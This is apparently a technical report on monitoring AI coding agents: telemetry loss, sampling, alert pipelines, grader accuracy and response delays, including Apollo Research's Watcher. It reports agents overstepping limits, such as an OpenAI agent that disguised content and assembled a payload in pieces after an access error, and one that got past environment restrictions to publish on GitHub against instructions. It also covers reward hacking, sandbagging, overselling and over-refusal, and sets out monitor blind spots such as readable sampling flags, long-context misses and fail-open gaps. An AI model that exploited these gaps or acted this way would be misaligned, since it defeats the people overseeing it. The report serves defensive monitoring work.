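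A single coding agent on a laptop probably won't overflow the queue. Claude Code makes three spans per tool call, so a run with 300 model calls and 300 tool calls would produce 1,201 spans, which would all fit in a default-size queue even if no export succeeded.

The operator of a busy server can enlarge the queue, which uses some memory. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* recommends a queue of 4,096 to 8,192 spans in production, enough for 41 to 82 seconds at 100 spans a second. A developer can also make the program wait for space in the queue. In the Go version of the library, a full queue drops spans unless the developer changes the `BlockOnQueueFull` setting, according to a comment in Debian's *batch_span_processor.go*. With blocking on, a slow collector would delay the agents, and the organisation would lose the main advantage of monitoring out of band.

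Not every implementation follows the specification, either. OpenTelemetry's Python documentation notes that the setting for the log export time limit "currently does nothing".

Records from the end of a run are the most likely to be lost. When Claude Code exits normally, it tries to send whatever is still in its buffer, but only for a short time. If someone kills the process, the buffer is lost, along with records of perhaps the last five seconds of the run, which could be the ones an investigator needs. The trace also lacks a span for any unfinished step, because the batching processor exports only finished spans. If the engineer had noticed something odd and killed the run during tool call 4, the trace would probably have had a span for tool call 3 but none for tool call 4.

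By default, Claude Code gives no warning when an export fails. If the collector is unreachable or rejects the data, Claude Code drops the telemetry and the agent continues. Since version 2.1.179, developers using the Agent SDK can turn on a setting that reports these errors. Some organisations use a script to supply the login details for their collector. If the script fails, no telemetry arrives from the session until the script works again.

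Some records arrive with parts missing. Even with content capture on, Claude Code truncates long values in its traces at 60 KB by default, though it marks the cut and records the original length. It also includes a tool's output in the trace only if the call succeeds. A reviewer looking for failed attempts to get around a restriction would need other records, such as the error message in the `tool_result` event.

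### Records that arrive but don't connect

The monitor can receive every span and still lack a usable record of the run. Spans are linked into a trace by identifiers called the trace context, which one program usually passes to the next in a `traceparent` header. If a program doesn't pass it on, the next program starts a new trace. The monitor might then receive the instruction in one trace and the actions in another.

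In IBM's system of six agents, each agent writes its own log, so following a request from one agent to another means joining their logs. The paper suggests passing the trace context through the protocol the agents use to exchange messages.

Claude Code can link its spans to Anthropic's servers and to shell commands. By default, it creates neither link when its model calls go through a custom proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. An organisation that routes Claude Code through its own gateway, perhaps to monitor it better, therefore loses both links unless it sets `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1`.

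Programs that Claude Code starts also don't receive its export settings. A company's build tool could read the identifier and label its spans correctly, but it would have nowhere to send them unless someone configured it separately.

Broken links can also distort the coverage figure. If one run splits into four traces, a program that counts traces as runs will count it four times.

### OpenAI's outage of December 2024

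Dropping records when a queue fills protects the running program from its own telemetry. OpenAI had a different kind of telemetry failure on 11 December 2024, when a new monitoring service took ChatGPT, its API and its video generator, Sora, offline for much of an afternoon. The service measured OpenAI's infrastructure, not agent runs, but like an out-of-band agent monitor, it was outside the request path.

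OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes what happened. The company uses Kubernetes, software that runs programs across large groups of machines called clusters. Each cluster has a control plane that administers it. The new service was supposed to collect detailed measurements of the control planes. Instead, its configuration made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and the work each request required grew with the size of the cluster. If n machines each send a request that takes work proportional to n, the total load grows with n². A test cluster a tenth the size would have a hundredth of the load, which may help explain why OpenAI's test the day before found nothing wrong.

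Overloading the control planes also broke DNS, the directory that OpenAI's services use to find one another. Each machine had a temporary copy of the directory, so services kept working at first and the rollout continued. As those copies expired over the next 20 minutes, services began to fail. OpenAI had checked how much processor time and memory the new service would use, but not how much load it would put on the control planes.

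Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16, when customers began to notice problems. But they couldn't remove the service because the control planes they needed were too overloaded to access. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking other requests to the control planes and adding capacity to them. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m.

The telemetry service didn't give verdicts, so no customer request had to wait for one. The danger came from something the service shared with production. Agent telemetry can also share resources with the agent, such as the processor, disk and network connection of the machine where it runs, so an organisation should test the telemetry at full scale before deploying it everywhere at once.

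### Sampling

Organisations also discard records on purpose, mostly to save on storage. Sampling can happen before a trace starts or after it ends.

OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default. An operator who wants to keep 10% can use a sampler that decides at the start of each trace. It takes 56 random bits, usually from the trace identifier, and keeps the trace if they form a number at or above a threshold, here 90% of the way up the range. Every program that applies the same threshold to the same identifier makes the same decision, so the parts of a run are all kept or all dropped. An older OpenTelemetry sampler doesn't guarantee this, because the specification never fixed its exact algorithm and libraries in different programming languages may make different decisions about the same trace.

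Sampling at the start saves resources because programs don't have to send traces that won't be kept. But the sampler has only the information available then, such as the name of the first span and a few attributes. It could keep every run by an agent with access to production systems and 10% of other runs, but it couldn't pick out the runs in which the agent later opened a file of keys.

Sampling at the end can use such details. A collector holds all the spans of a trace until the run is over, or seems to be, and then applies a rule, such as keeping every trace with an error or a refused tool call. This takes more memory, especially for runs that last for hours, and some spans may arrive after the decision. The rule also has to match the problem. The example run had no errors or refused tool calls, and its tests passed, so a collector that kept only runs with visible trouble would have discarded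 it. It makes sense to also keep a random share of the apparently ordinary runs.

Sampling at the start may also let an agent find out whether anyone is keeping its trace. The trace context includes a flag for the sampling decision, and Claude Code puts the trace context where shell commands can read it. An agent in a similar harness could read the flag before doing anything else. If the collector decides afterwards, the agent can't read the decision in advance.

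Sampling whole runs is much more likely to keep every step of an attack than sampling single spans at the same rate. Suppose an attack within one run has three steps, reading a file of keys, encoding it and uploading it, and each has its own span. If the system keeps each span with an independent probability of 10%, the chance that it keeps all three is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If it keeps 10% of whole runs, the chance is 1 in 10.

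Repeated misbehaviour is easier to catch. If there are 20 bad runs, a 10% sample of runs has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one. A 10% sample of spans has only a 2% chance of capturing at least one of the 20 attacks intact. Sampling whole runs would give a 95% chance with 29 bad runs at the same sampling rate, or with 20 bad runs and a sample of about 14%.

The monitor still has to detect the bad runs it examines. If it detects half of them, the 88% falls to 64%. If an agent deletes a production database once, a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing that run.

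Someone who is thinking only about cost may choose the sampling rule, or another agent may choose it. One of the agents in IBM's system examines storage costs, recommends a sampling policy and applies it after asking the user. In tests on constructed scenarios, it applied a policy in nine cases and chose the best sampling method in five of them. The scoring covered its tool calls and answers, but not whether the remaining traces would be useful to a security reviewer.

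An organisation can sample its traces and still keep complete counts. OpenTelemetry has an option that passes every span to the part of the program that computes measurements, even if the program exports only a tenth of them. The counts take little storage and give the organisation a total to compare with the number of spans that arrived.

### Finding the gaps

Noticing a missing record requires some idea of what should have arrived. Sequence numbers provide this within a session. Claude's agents number their events, and Panther, a vendor of security monitoring software, describes the number as a counter that increases throughout a session. If events 1, 2, 3 and 5 arrive, event 4 is probably missing. An increasing counter may skip numbers, though, so it's worth checking first on a complete session that it goes up by one each time.

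Sequence numbers can't reveal events missing from the end of a session, or a session that sent nothing. Losses can also go unnoticed when a session resumes. Anthropic warns that a resumed Cowork session keeps its identifier but restarts its numbering. Suppose a session produces events 1 to 8, stops, resumes, and produces events 1 to 5. If the last three events before the stop are lost, the monitor receives 1 to 5 twice, with no gap in either series.

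Spans have no such numbers, but a span whose parent never arrived shows that something is missing. This check can't detect a missing span that had no children, as would often be the case for a tool call.

Heartbeats can reveal that a whole source has gone silent. A heartbeat is a small record that a program sends at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. If a server's heartbeat stops, the operator knows to check the server. Laptops, however, trigger false alarms whenever someone closes the lid. A heartbeat also shows only that its own route works, so one that travels with the metrics can arrive normally while the event exporter is off. A scheduled test run is a better check. For example, an agent could update a dependency in a dummy project every hour, and a program could check that all ten spans arrived. Neither method finds an agent that nobody expected to report.

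To find unknown agents, an organisation needs a usage count from outside its telemetry. The model provider's bill is a good place to start, because it includes every call on the organisation's account. If the provider billed 500 million tokens and the telemetry adds up to 480 million, about 4% of the usage is unaccounted for. The comparison needs some tolerance because Claude Code's spans may omit token counts for failed or aborted requests, cached tokens have their own fields, and the costs in Cowork's events are approximate. But if the organisation ignores differences under 1%, it could miss 100,000 average-sized runs out of ten million, which is ten times the ceiling implied by OpenAI's 0.1%.

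A bill also can't show that records of tool calls were lost if the records of model calls arrived. It doesn't cover agents that use a personal account or a model running on the engineer's own machine.

An organisation that issues a separate credential to each agent, as in the Redpanda design, can also look for credentials that have been used but never appear in the telemetry. This works badly when agents share credentials or borrow a developer's. It also can't separate the customers of an application that makes all its model calls with one credential. Anthropic recommends that such applications add the customer's identity to each run's telemetry.

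Network flow records list which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data it sent. A firewall or router can produce them without the agent's help. A machine that regularly contacts a model provider's API but sends no telemetry may be running an unknown agent, even if the agent uses a personal account. Flow records could also show the upload in the example run as a connection that doesn't match any tool call. They don't include the content of encrypted traffic, so an analyst can't easily tell an agent from any other program that calls a model. They also miss models that run locally and laptops that connect from home without using the company's network.

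Two of these counts can give a rough estimate of what is missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose the telemetry shows agents on 900 machines, the flow records show agents on 800, and 750 machines appear in both. If the two records are independent, the estimated total is 900 × 800 ÷ 750, or 960 machines. Together the records contain 950 different machines, so about ten are in neither.

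The estimate is probably too low, because the records are unlikely to be independent. If an engineer runs a custom agent at home with a personal account, that run would be missing from the telemetry, the flow records and the bill for the same reason.

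## How the monitor turns records into alerts

The monitor uses a run's records to determine whether a person should review the run. OpenAI's internal coding agents produced tens of millions of runs in five months, far more than the company's staff could read. At that scale, a monitor has to use a series of increasingly expensive filters. Each filter processes only the material the previous one kept, so it can't recover anything discarded earlier.

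| Stage | What it does | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Joins the records of one run and puts them in order | Records it can't match to a run |
| Shortening | Cuts the run to a length the reader can handle | Text that seemed unimportant, or links between distant steps |
| Fixed rules | Look for known patterns | Runs that fit no pattern, if only matches go forward |
| Cheap model | Scores every remaining run | Runs that score below a threshold |
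| Stronger model | Reads the rest and assigns a severity | Runs it considers harmless |
| Person | Investigates the alert | Alerts closed as false |

### From spans to a readable transcript

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out most of these steps. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR, all of which test AI models, helped write it. The guide is aimed more at tests than at deployed agents, so a few of its practices need changing for monitoring. Its worked example first removes incomplete runs, which would distort a test score. A monitor should keep them, since somebody may have killed a run because it was going wrong.

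A program assembles a run by rebuilding the tree of spans from their identifiers and sorting the spans by time. It then adds any records it can match from other observation points. The clocks of two machines may disagree by a second or so, which is enough to make an upload appear before the command that caused it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a free tool for analysing transcripts, can import runs from Claude Code, LangSmith, MLflow and several other sources.

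This is also the time to add facts the run doesn't contain. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the models that check test runs for cheating also receive the task's intended solution, which makes a shortcut much easier to recognise. For the dependency update, a reviewer would want to know how old the new release was and which hosts the package manager normally contacts.

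The assembled run is often too long for the monitor to read at once. Dropping tool outputs usually saves a lot of space in a coding run, since they include whole files and test logs, but without them the monitor can't check whether the tests passed. Splitting the run into chunks keeps all the text but can separate related events, such as the opening of a key file in chunk 2 and an upload in chunk 9. Summarizing the run is riskier still, because the model that writes the summary has to judge what is suspicious before the monitor has seen anything.

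Giving a model judge less text doesn't always make it less accurate, though. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared 12 model judges on more than 1,300 expert-labelled runs of web-browsing agents, and found that a judge given a simplified version of the run could agree with the experts more than earlier approaches had.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that a program can check without a language model. The simplest rules search single records for a phrase, such as "permission denied". Rules about a whole run can also check how records relate to each other. One rule might check the order of events and flag any run in which a process opens a file of keys and later connects to an address outside an approved list. Another might count events and flag the twentieth failure of the same tool call. A third might flag any run in which the agent both edits the project's tests and reports that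 they pass.

The rule about the order of events would catch the upload in the example run only if the trace included operating system events. It would also flag a deployment script that reads a cloud key and then connects to the cloud service, until someone added the service's address to the list of allowed addresses.

Rules that look for particular words easily miss cases that are worded differently. Dubois and colleagues tried to find test runs in which the agent had refused the task by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but when they read the transcripts, they saw that models also refused in many other words. A language model given written definitions did far better, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.998 on 400 samples. A review of the results still found agents that had given up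 by claiming the task was unsolvable, so the team had to expand the definition of a refusal to include them.

Rules can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* reports that the rules benchmarks use to judge a web agent's success tend to reject many valid runs.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) directly compared a rule with a model judge. Coding agents were given problems that made reward hacking easy, meaning they could get the score without doing the task, for example by editing the test file or writing the expected answers into the program. A rule that detects edits to the test file can't detect answers written into the program. The model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and extra tests hidden from the agent added very little.

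Fixed rules are still useful because they take almost no compute, give the same result for the same input, and are unaffected by any instructions to the reviewer that a run's text might contain. It seems best to use them only to add runs to the review queue, never to remove any.

### A cheap model, then a stronger one

A small model can score every run at low cost. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to map each run to a point in space, with similar runs close together, and a simple classifier to separate the hacks from the rest. At a threshold where 5% of clean runs caused a false alarm, this system caught 83% of the hacks. A language model judge with the same information caught 71%, at roughly ten thousand times the cost per run. The judge did slightly better on a measure that averages over all thresholds (0.951 against 0.947). However,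 the small network was trained on runs from the same collection as the test runs, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar agent.

A 5% false-alarm rate is quite good for a first stage, because it leaves the stronger model with 95% less to read, although 17% of hacks are missed at this stage and never reach that model. The same rate would be far too high if every alert went to a person, since a million clean runs would produce 50,000 alerts.

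Dubois and colleagues give practical advice on writing the stronger model's instructions. The instructions should say that the job is to grade a transcript, because models sometimes continue the agent's task instead. Since models also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, the instructions should ask for message numbers as evidence. An "other" category helps the model report problems nobody had thought of.

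CAISI has three models score each transcript from 1 to 10 for confidence that the agent cheated. In its published results, CAISI counts a detection when the average score is at least 5. Averaging can hide disagreement between the models. For example, scores of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7 and count as no detection, although one model gave the highest possible score. Dubois and colleagues suggest sending such disagreements to a person.

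In the last automatic step, the monitor assigns a severity, which usually determines who gets the alert and how urgently. Severity is separate from confidence, so a 20% chance that an agent copied customer data may deserve attention before a near certainty that it skipped a code formatting check. If a monitor outputs only one number that combines severity and confidence, it is hard to tell them apart.

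### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

OpenAI skips the cheap stage. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the company's monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was one of its strongest models at the time. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including the user's and developer's messages, the chain of thought, the tool calls and their outputs. It assigns a category and a severity, and people see only the sessions it flags. OpenAI says this protects employees' privacy as well as saving labour. Few other organisations could afford to have such a strong model read everything.

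The monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in its first five months, many of them from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation triggered the highest severity, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden goal. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, and found others that would probably have gone unnoticed.

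In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps, none of which looked bad by itself, before settling on an approach that respected the limits. OpenAI found that its developer prompt had encouraged the workarounds. Rewording the prompt made such incidents rarer but did not end them.

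Readers of OpenAI's announcement raised two objections to these results. One was that employee reports are a weak test, since people mostly report what is easy to notice. A monitor that caught every obvious case and no subtle ones would have the same perfect record. A perfect record is also weaker evidence when there are few reports. A monitor that catches 60% of the kind of cases employees report would have an 8% chance of catching all five if there were five reports, but almost no chance of catching all fifty if there were fifty.

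One of the researchers behind the monitor replied that an agent would have to invent a way of evading it. Current models write down much of their planning and seem unable to control their chain of thought very well, so the monitor would probably catch them working on one. The researcher added that attacking the monitor on purpose was a high priority. This is a reasonable answer for OpenAI, which has the raw reasoning, but it doesn't apply to most customers of closed models, because they don't have that access. OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI notes that the test is easier than real use in several respects.

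The other objection was that a model may be a poor judge of copies of itself. If GPT-5.4 started scheming, a second copy might not report it. The researcher accepted that this risk needs watching, but thought that using the strongest models was right on balance. OpenAI also runs several monitors on each run, including older models, and most of the misbehaviour it finds comes from models trying too hard to finish the task.

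That last point is somewhat circular, because much of the evidence about what the agents do comes from the monitors. A monitor can also be biased without scheming. Dubois and colleagues cite several studies in which graders sometimes favoured their own outputs or those of similar models, by amounts that varied with the data. A model that treats a workaround as reasonable when coding may well do the same when grading. Using older models from the same company as monitors helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ from the agent's.

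### Ten bad runs in a million

Suppose an organisation has one million runs, ten of them bad. Its monitor catches 90% of bad runs (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of clean ones. It will flag nine of the ten bad runs and about 1,000 of the 999,990 clean runs. A person who opens one of the roughly 1,009 alerts has less than a 1% chance of finding a bad run.

In general, if p is the share of bad runs, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then:

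share of alerts that are true = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

When bad runs are this rare, the false-alarm rate f affects the share of alerts that are true far more than the sensitivity s does. Perfect sensitivity would give 10 true alerts out of 1,010, while halving the false-alarm rate would give 9 out of 509.

A second stage that rereads only the flagged runs can help a great deal, depending on how many false alarms it removes:

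| | Bad runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second stage keeps 90% of true alerts and 1% of false ones | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Second stage keeps 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones | 8.1 | 200 | 3.9% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the alerts from the first stage alone would take 168 hours. Adding the better of the two second stages would cut that to three hours, but the monitor would miss about one more run.

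The middle row is probably optimistic for two similar models that read the same shortened transcript, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. A second stage that retrieves new information should do better. For the dependency update, it could fetch and read the new release's install script.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a bad run. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of the real coding sessions it examined from a collection called SWE-chat. At that rate, a million runs would include 19,000 bad ones, and the same monitor would produce about 17,100 true alerts and 981 false ones, so 95% of its alerts would be true.

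OpenAI's moderate alerts came to at most one run in 10,000, a rate nearly 200 times lower than the other project's. The agents and users were different, but most of the gap may come from the projects' different thresholds for counting a case. OpenAI's false alarms at that severity can't exceed 0.01% of runs, but s can't be estimated from the alert rate.

The sensitivity s is hard to measure on real traffic. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling the runs that a scanner did not flag, which works well for common problems. But here only one of the 999,000 unflagged runs is a miss, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. The practical alternative is to plant cases of misbehaviour, though this measures sensitivity only to the kinds somebody thought to plant.

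### How often model graders are wrong

Published tests rarely measure monitors at false-alarm rates near 0.1%. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a set of 10,919 agent runs on software and research problems. The best monitors scored 0.96 on reward hacking and 0.91 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), where the score is the chance that the monitor rates a random bad run as more suspicious than a random clean one. Like Belenky and colleagues, METR also reports performance at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is fifty times the rate in the example.

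A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be hard to test with MALT. A monitor with that rate would raise about one false alarm on the dataset's 1,014 clean runs that people had checked. Another 8,229 runs are presumed clean, but METR expects 6% of those labels to be wrong. Those roughly 490 mislabeled runs would make it hard to count the eight or so false alarms expected in this larger group.

Graders do best with explicit criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone-operating agents, a model judge agreed with a human on 97% of verdicts about task completion across 100 sampled runs. That is good enough for many benchmarks, although *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge wrong on 10–15% of runs can substantially change the ranking of agents. A monitor that wrongly flagged even 3% of clean runs would raise 30,000 false alarms per million clean runs.

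*BabelJudge* (2026) lists mistakes specific to agent runs, such as preferring the longer of two runs or missing a wrong argument in a tool call. The second could matter a lot to a monitor, because the argument may be the only difference between deleting a test database and deleting the real one.

Monitors can miss more dangerous actions when transcripts are long. *Classifier Context Rot* added 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work before transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 then missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The paper adjusted the prompts to keep false alarms below 2% but did not measure the rate precisely, so its comparison between lengths is more reliable than its comparison between models.

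Detection was worst for actions in the middle of the input. With 500,000 tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning caught 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 used extended reasoning, and its detection rate fell much less. Newer models may do better, but OpenAI reported using GPT-5.4 for its monitor, so that monitor could perform worse on very long sessions than on short ones.

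Reminding the model after each tool call to look for harmful actions helped with obvious cases but not subtle ones. Checking the run at several points also helped, because each action is then recent in at least one check. If every check includes the whole run so far, the number of tokens to read grows quickly. For a run of 300 tool calls with 1,000 tokens each, a single check at the end requires reading 300,000 tokens. Checking after every call would require 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 300), or about 45 million tokens, which is about 150 times as many as the single check. Checking after every thirtieth call would require 1.65 million, or 5.5 times as many as the single check.

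### What a whole run shows that single calls don't

Despite these problems with length, the monitor needs to read several steps together, because some misbehaviour exists only across them. For example, OpenAI's agent assembled a payload in pieces, and a check on each call alone would have passed every piece. The monitor also needs the error messages, because trying a second route to a file is normal, but trying one straight after a refusal may be an attempt to get around the refusal.

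The monitor also needs the whole run to detect false claims of success. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions had severe overselling, where the agent made its work sound better than it was. To check a claim such as "all tests pass", the monitor has to compare it with the test output, which may be fifty messages earlier. Later steps can also change how an earlier step should be judged. An agent may refuse at first and then do the work, so Dubois and colleagues had their refusal scanner read complete transcripts.

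*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that the usual tests of computer-using agents check only the final state of the machine, not how the agent reached it. An agent could switch off a firewall, finish its task and switch the firewall back on, and these tests would miss it. *OSWorld-Pro* therefore uses a judge to decide, for each step, which part of the task the agent was working on and whether it made progress.

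The transcript of the dependency update contains nothing suspicious, so reading all of it would not have been enough to detect the theft of the keys.

### What appears only when runs are compared

Comparing runs can reveal a problem that a single run would not. Suppose a company's agents update 400 dependencies in a day, and the operating system's records show that 12 of those runs contacted the same unfamiliar address while the other 388 did not. One such connection could be to a download mirror. But if all 12 runs installed the same new release, that release is the most likely cause. Comparison works badly on problems that all runs share, because if every update had contacted the address, the connection would have looked normal.

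Comparison can also show that a whole set of results doesn't mean what it seemed to. In a 2025 case study, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Staff read a sample of the failed attempts, counted messages and tool calls in all the transcripts, and then used keyword searches and a language model to check for particular behaviours.

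The counts revealed a serious fault. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in these were refusals. It submitted most of them through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Anyone reading one transcript would have noticed a refusal, but only the totals showed that the model had not really tried a third of the tasks, so UK AISI could not say what it was capable of. The counts also showed that two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

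The study used the language model in a fairly crude way. The model read one message at a time, without the tool calls, on a subset of the runs. To present the results, UK AISI assumed its labels were accurate.

The grader can also improve when it reads runs side by side. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection* (2026), GPT-5.2 detected 45% of reward hacks when it judged runs one at a time and 63% when it could compare them with others. Hacks that depended on the meaning of the task remained much harder to find than those visible in the form of the code. Detection also varied substantially with the size of the groups and the ratio of clean to hacked runs, which is a problem for monitoring because bad runs may be so rare that almost every group would contain none. Grouping runs by task or by installed package would at least put similar ones together.

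An alert about one run is also a reason to search the others. During a cyber evaluation in 2026, an alert led UK AISI staff to a run in which an agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. They then searched all 122 runs for similar incidents, using automated scans and expert reading.

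## The delay between an action and the response to it

An alert about a harmful action is of little use if it comes too late for anyone to do anything about it. Detection delay is the time from an action to the moment when a person or an automated system can respond to it.

### Where the time goes

| Part of the delay | What happens | What makes it long |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the run to end or pause | Nothing yet, if the monitor reads only finished or idle runs | Runs that last for hours |
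| Export | The records travel to the monitor's store | A collector that is down |
| Queueing | The run waits for a free monitor | Many runs that end at once |
| Grading | One or more models read the run | Long transcripts and several stages |
| Human review | A person finds out whether the alert is true | Nights, weekends and a pile of false alarms |
| Decision to act | Someone chooses a response | Doubt about who may stop the work |

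*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which the same human reviewers do the last two steps, judging whether flagged activity is concerning and deciding what to do about it. In a large company, different people may do these jobs. An engineer on night duty might be able to confirm an alert but not stop another team's experiment.

Suppose an agent acts every five seconds in a run that lasts six hours. It takes a harmful step after one hour, and the review is ready 30 minutes after the run ends. The delay is five and a half hours, or 19,800 seconds, which is enough time for 3,960 more actions. The agent takes 3,600 of these before the run ends, and it takes the other 360 only if it goes straight on to another task.

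Waiting for the end of the run takes up five of the five and a half hours. Halving the review time to 15 minutes would shorten the delay by less than 5%. Starting the review before the run ends would help far more. If a monitor checked the run every 30 actions and took a minute to grade it, the verdict would arrive at most 210 seconds, or 42 actions, after the harmful step. A person would still have to review the alert, unless the monitor could pause the run by itself.

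A promised review time means little unless its starting point is stated. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed each session within 30 minutes of completion, according to IT Brief Australia. In August, OpenAI described a newer system that instead aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring "surfaces" concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

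Neither delay is measured from the harmful action. In the example, the March system could take five and a half hours. The August system would take up to one hour, or 720 actions, if it surfaced the step immediately, but longer if the step looked suspicious only in light of later steps.

The pause in the August system also depends on people. CyberScoop reported that unresolved issues would pause the work automatically, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, staff are expected to order the pause. OpenAI was still building a way to end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

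### Blocking and trailing review in Watcher

Apollo Research's product Watcher includes both an inline monitor and an out-of-band one, which Apollo Research calls blocking review and trailing review.

Blocking review judges a single tool call before it runs, while the agent waits. Fixed thresholds and command rules decide many calls immediately. In triage, a cheap model scores the remaining calls and can approve them but not refuse them. Calls that aren't approved go to "gateway review", where another model scores each from 1 to 10. Depending on the score and the organisation's thresholds, Watcher allows the call, denies it or asks the developer.

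Trailing review judges the session as a whole, and it cannot interrupt the agent or add anything to what the agent reads. It runs on Watcher's server and includes short summaries and a more thorough security check called a deep review. Under the default schedule, a session gets a deep review only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The session has been quiet for an hour.
- At least one tool call in it received a gateway review score of 7 or higher.
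- The session was active in the past 24 hours.
- It has had no deep review in the past 24 hours.

A scheduler looks for such sessions every five minutes. In the six-hour run, the harmful step comes at hour one and the session qualifies at hour seven. The deep review could begin five minutes later and take several more minutes, so the result would arrive more than six hours after the step. A session that ran for three days without an hour's break would get no scheduled deep review until it stopped, although a user with the right permissions could request one at any time.

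Apollo Research recommends trailing review for patterns that emerge over several turns, such as an agent that gradually goes beyond its task. But a session is scheduled for deep review only if a single call scores high. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a temporary folder, compresses the folder and uploads it to a file-sharing site that the team often uses. If the three calls score 3, 2 and 5, the session never qualifies, however bad the steps are together. A call approved by triage or a command rule has no gateway score. The dependency update has the same problem, because the install command looks routine.

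Gateway review has some defence against this. The grader can read the call together with the session's transcript, so it might recognise the upload as the last step of a theft and give it a 9. This works less well in long sessions, because Watcher cuts out the middle of a transcript that is too long for the grader, and the copying may have happened there.

An organisation can get around the rule by requesting deep reviews through Watcher's API, for example for a random sample of sessions with no high score, or for every session in which an agent handled customer data. Otherwise, the trailing monitor mostly rechecks sessions to which the blocking monitor has already given a high score.

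### When the monitor fails

When an inline monitor fails, the tool call keeps waiting, so someone has to decide in advance what happens to it. Watcher retries once after a temporary fault, such as a server error, but not after grading times out. Depending on a setting, it then asks the developer (the default), denies the call or allows it.

Asking the developer works only if one is there. In a Claude Code run started without an interactive prompt, Watcher denies the call instead, so an overnight run could keep running for hours while Watcher repeatedly denies its calls.

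Watcher is stricter when its client, the program on the developer's own machine, fails. In the mode that enforces its verdicts, Watcher holds a call that needs grading for about ten seconds, or up to two minutes while the client starts or updates, and then denies it regardless of the failure setting. Watcher refuses later calls quickly during the same outage, so the agent can do only what the fixed rules already permit.

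The option to allow calls keeps the agent working but leaves a gap in both kinds of review. After repeated failures, Watcher stops grading under this setting and lets calls through until gateway review works again. Calls without gateway scores can't trigger a scheduled deep review, so an organisation using this option would need to list the affected sessions after an outage and request deep reviews for them.

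A failure in trailing review doesn't affect the agent, so it doesn't show in the agent's work. If the scheduler stops, Watcher still records sessions and checks individual calls, but it starts no scheduled deep reviews. If a single deep review fails, Watcher retries it a few times, an hour apart, unless the transcript caused the failure, for example by being too long for the model. Very long runs may therefore be the hardest to get reviewed, although they offer the most room for harm spread over many steps. A regular test session with a call that should score above 7 would show whether a deep review still follows.

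### Which actions someone can undo

How much delay an organisation can tolerate depends on the action. If an agent edits a file under version control, a reviewer can restore the old version a week later. But if it emails a customer list to the wrong person, a review one minute later is too late to prevent the disclosure.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Yes | Any work that others built on the edit |
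| Giving an account more permissions | Yes | Whatever the account did with them |
| Deleting a database that has a backup | Mostly | The loss of changes made since the backup |
| Sending an access key to an outsider | No, but someone can make the key useless | Whatever the outsider did with it first |
| Publishing private work or sending an email | No | Every copy that somebody kept |

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an example of the last kind. OpenAI told an agent to post its results on a public benchmark only to Slack, an internal chat service. The benchmark's instructions asked participants to submit their results on GitHub, a public code host. The agent spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its test environment, then submitted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already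 seen the method. Six successive record submissions cited it, including one by a model from Anthropic. The damage was slight because the agent had published an improvement to a training method. If the submission had contained customer data, closing it would not have undone the disclosure.

Crosley, in *AI Agent Monitoring Needs Runtime Intervention*, recommends placing monitors at "commit points", where an agent goes from reversible analysis to an outside effect, such as a file write, payment, deployment or message. The list is broad, and stopping an agent at every file write would interrupt it constantly. Apollo Research uses a narrower criterion, assigning an action to blocking review if it could cause irreversible harm by itself.

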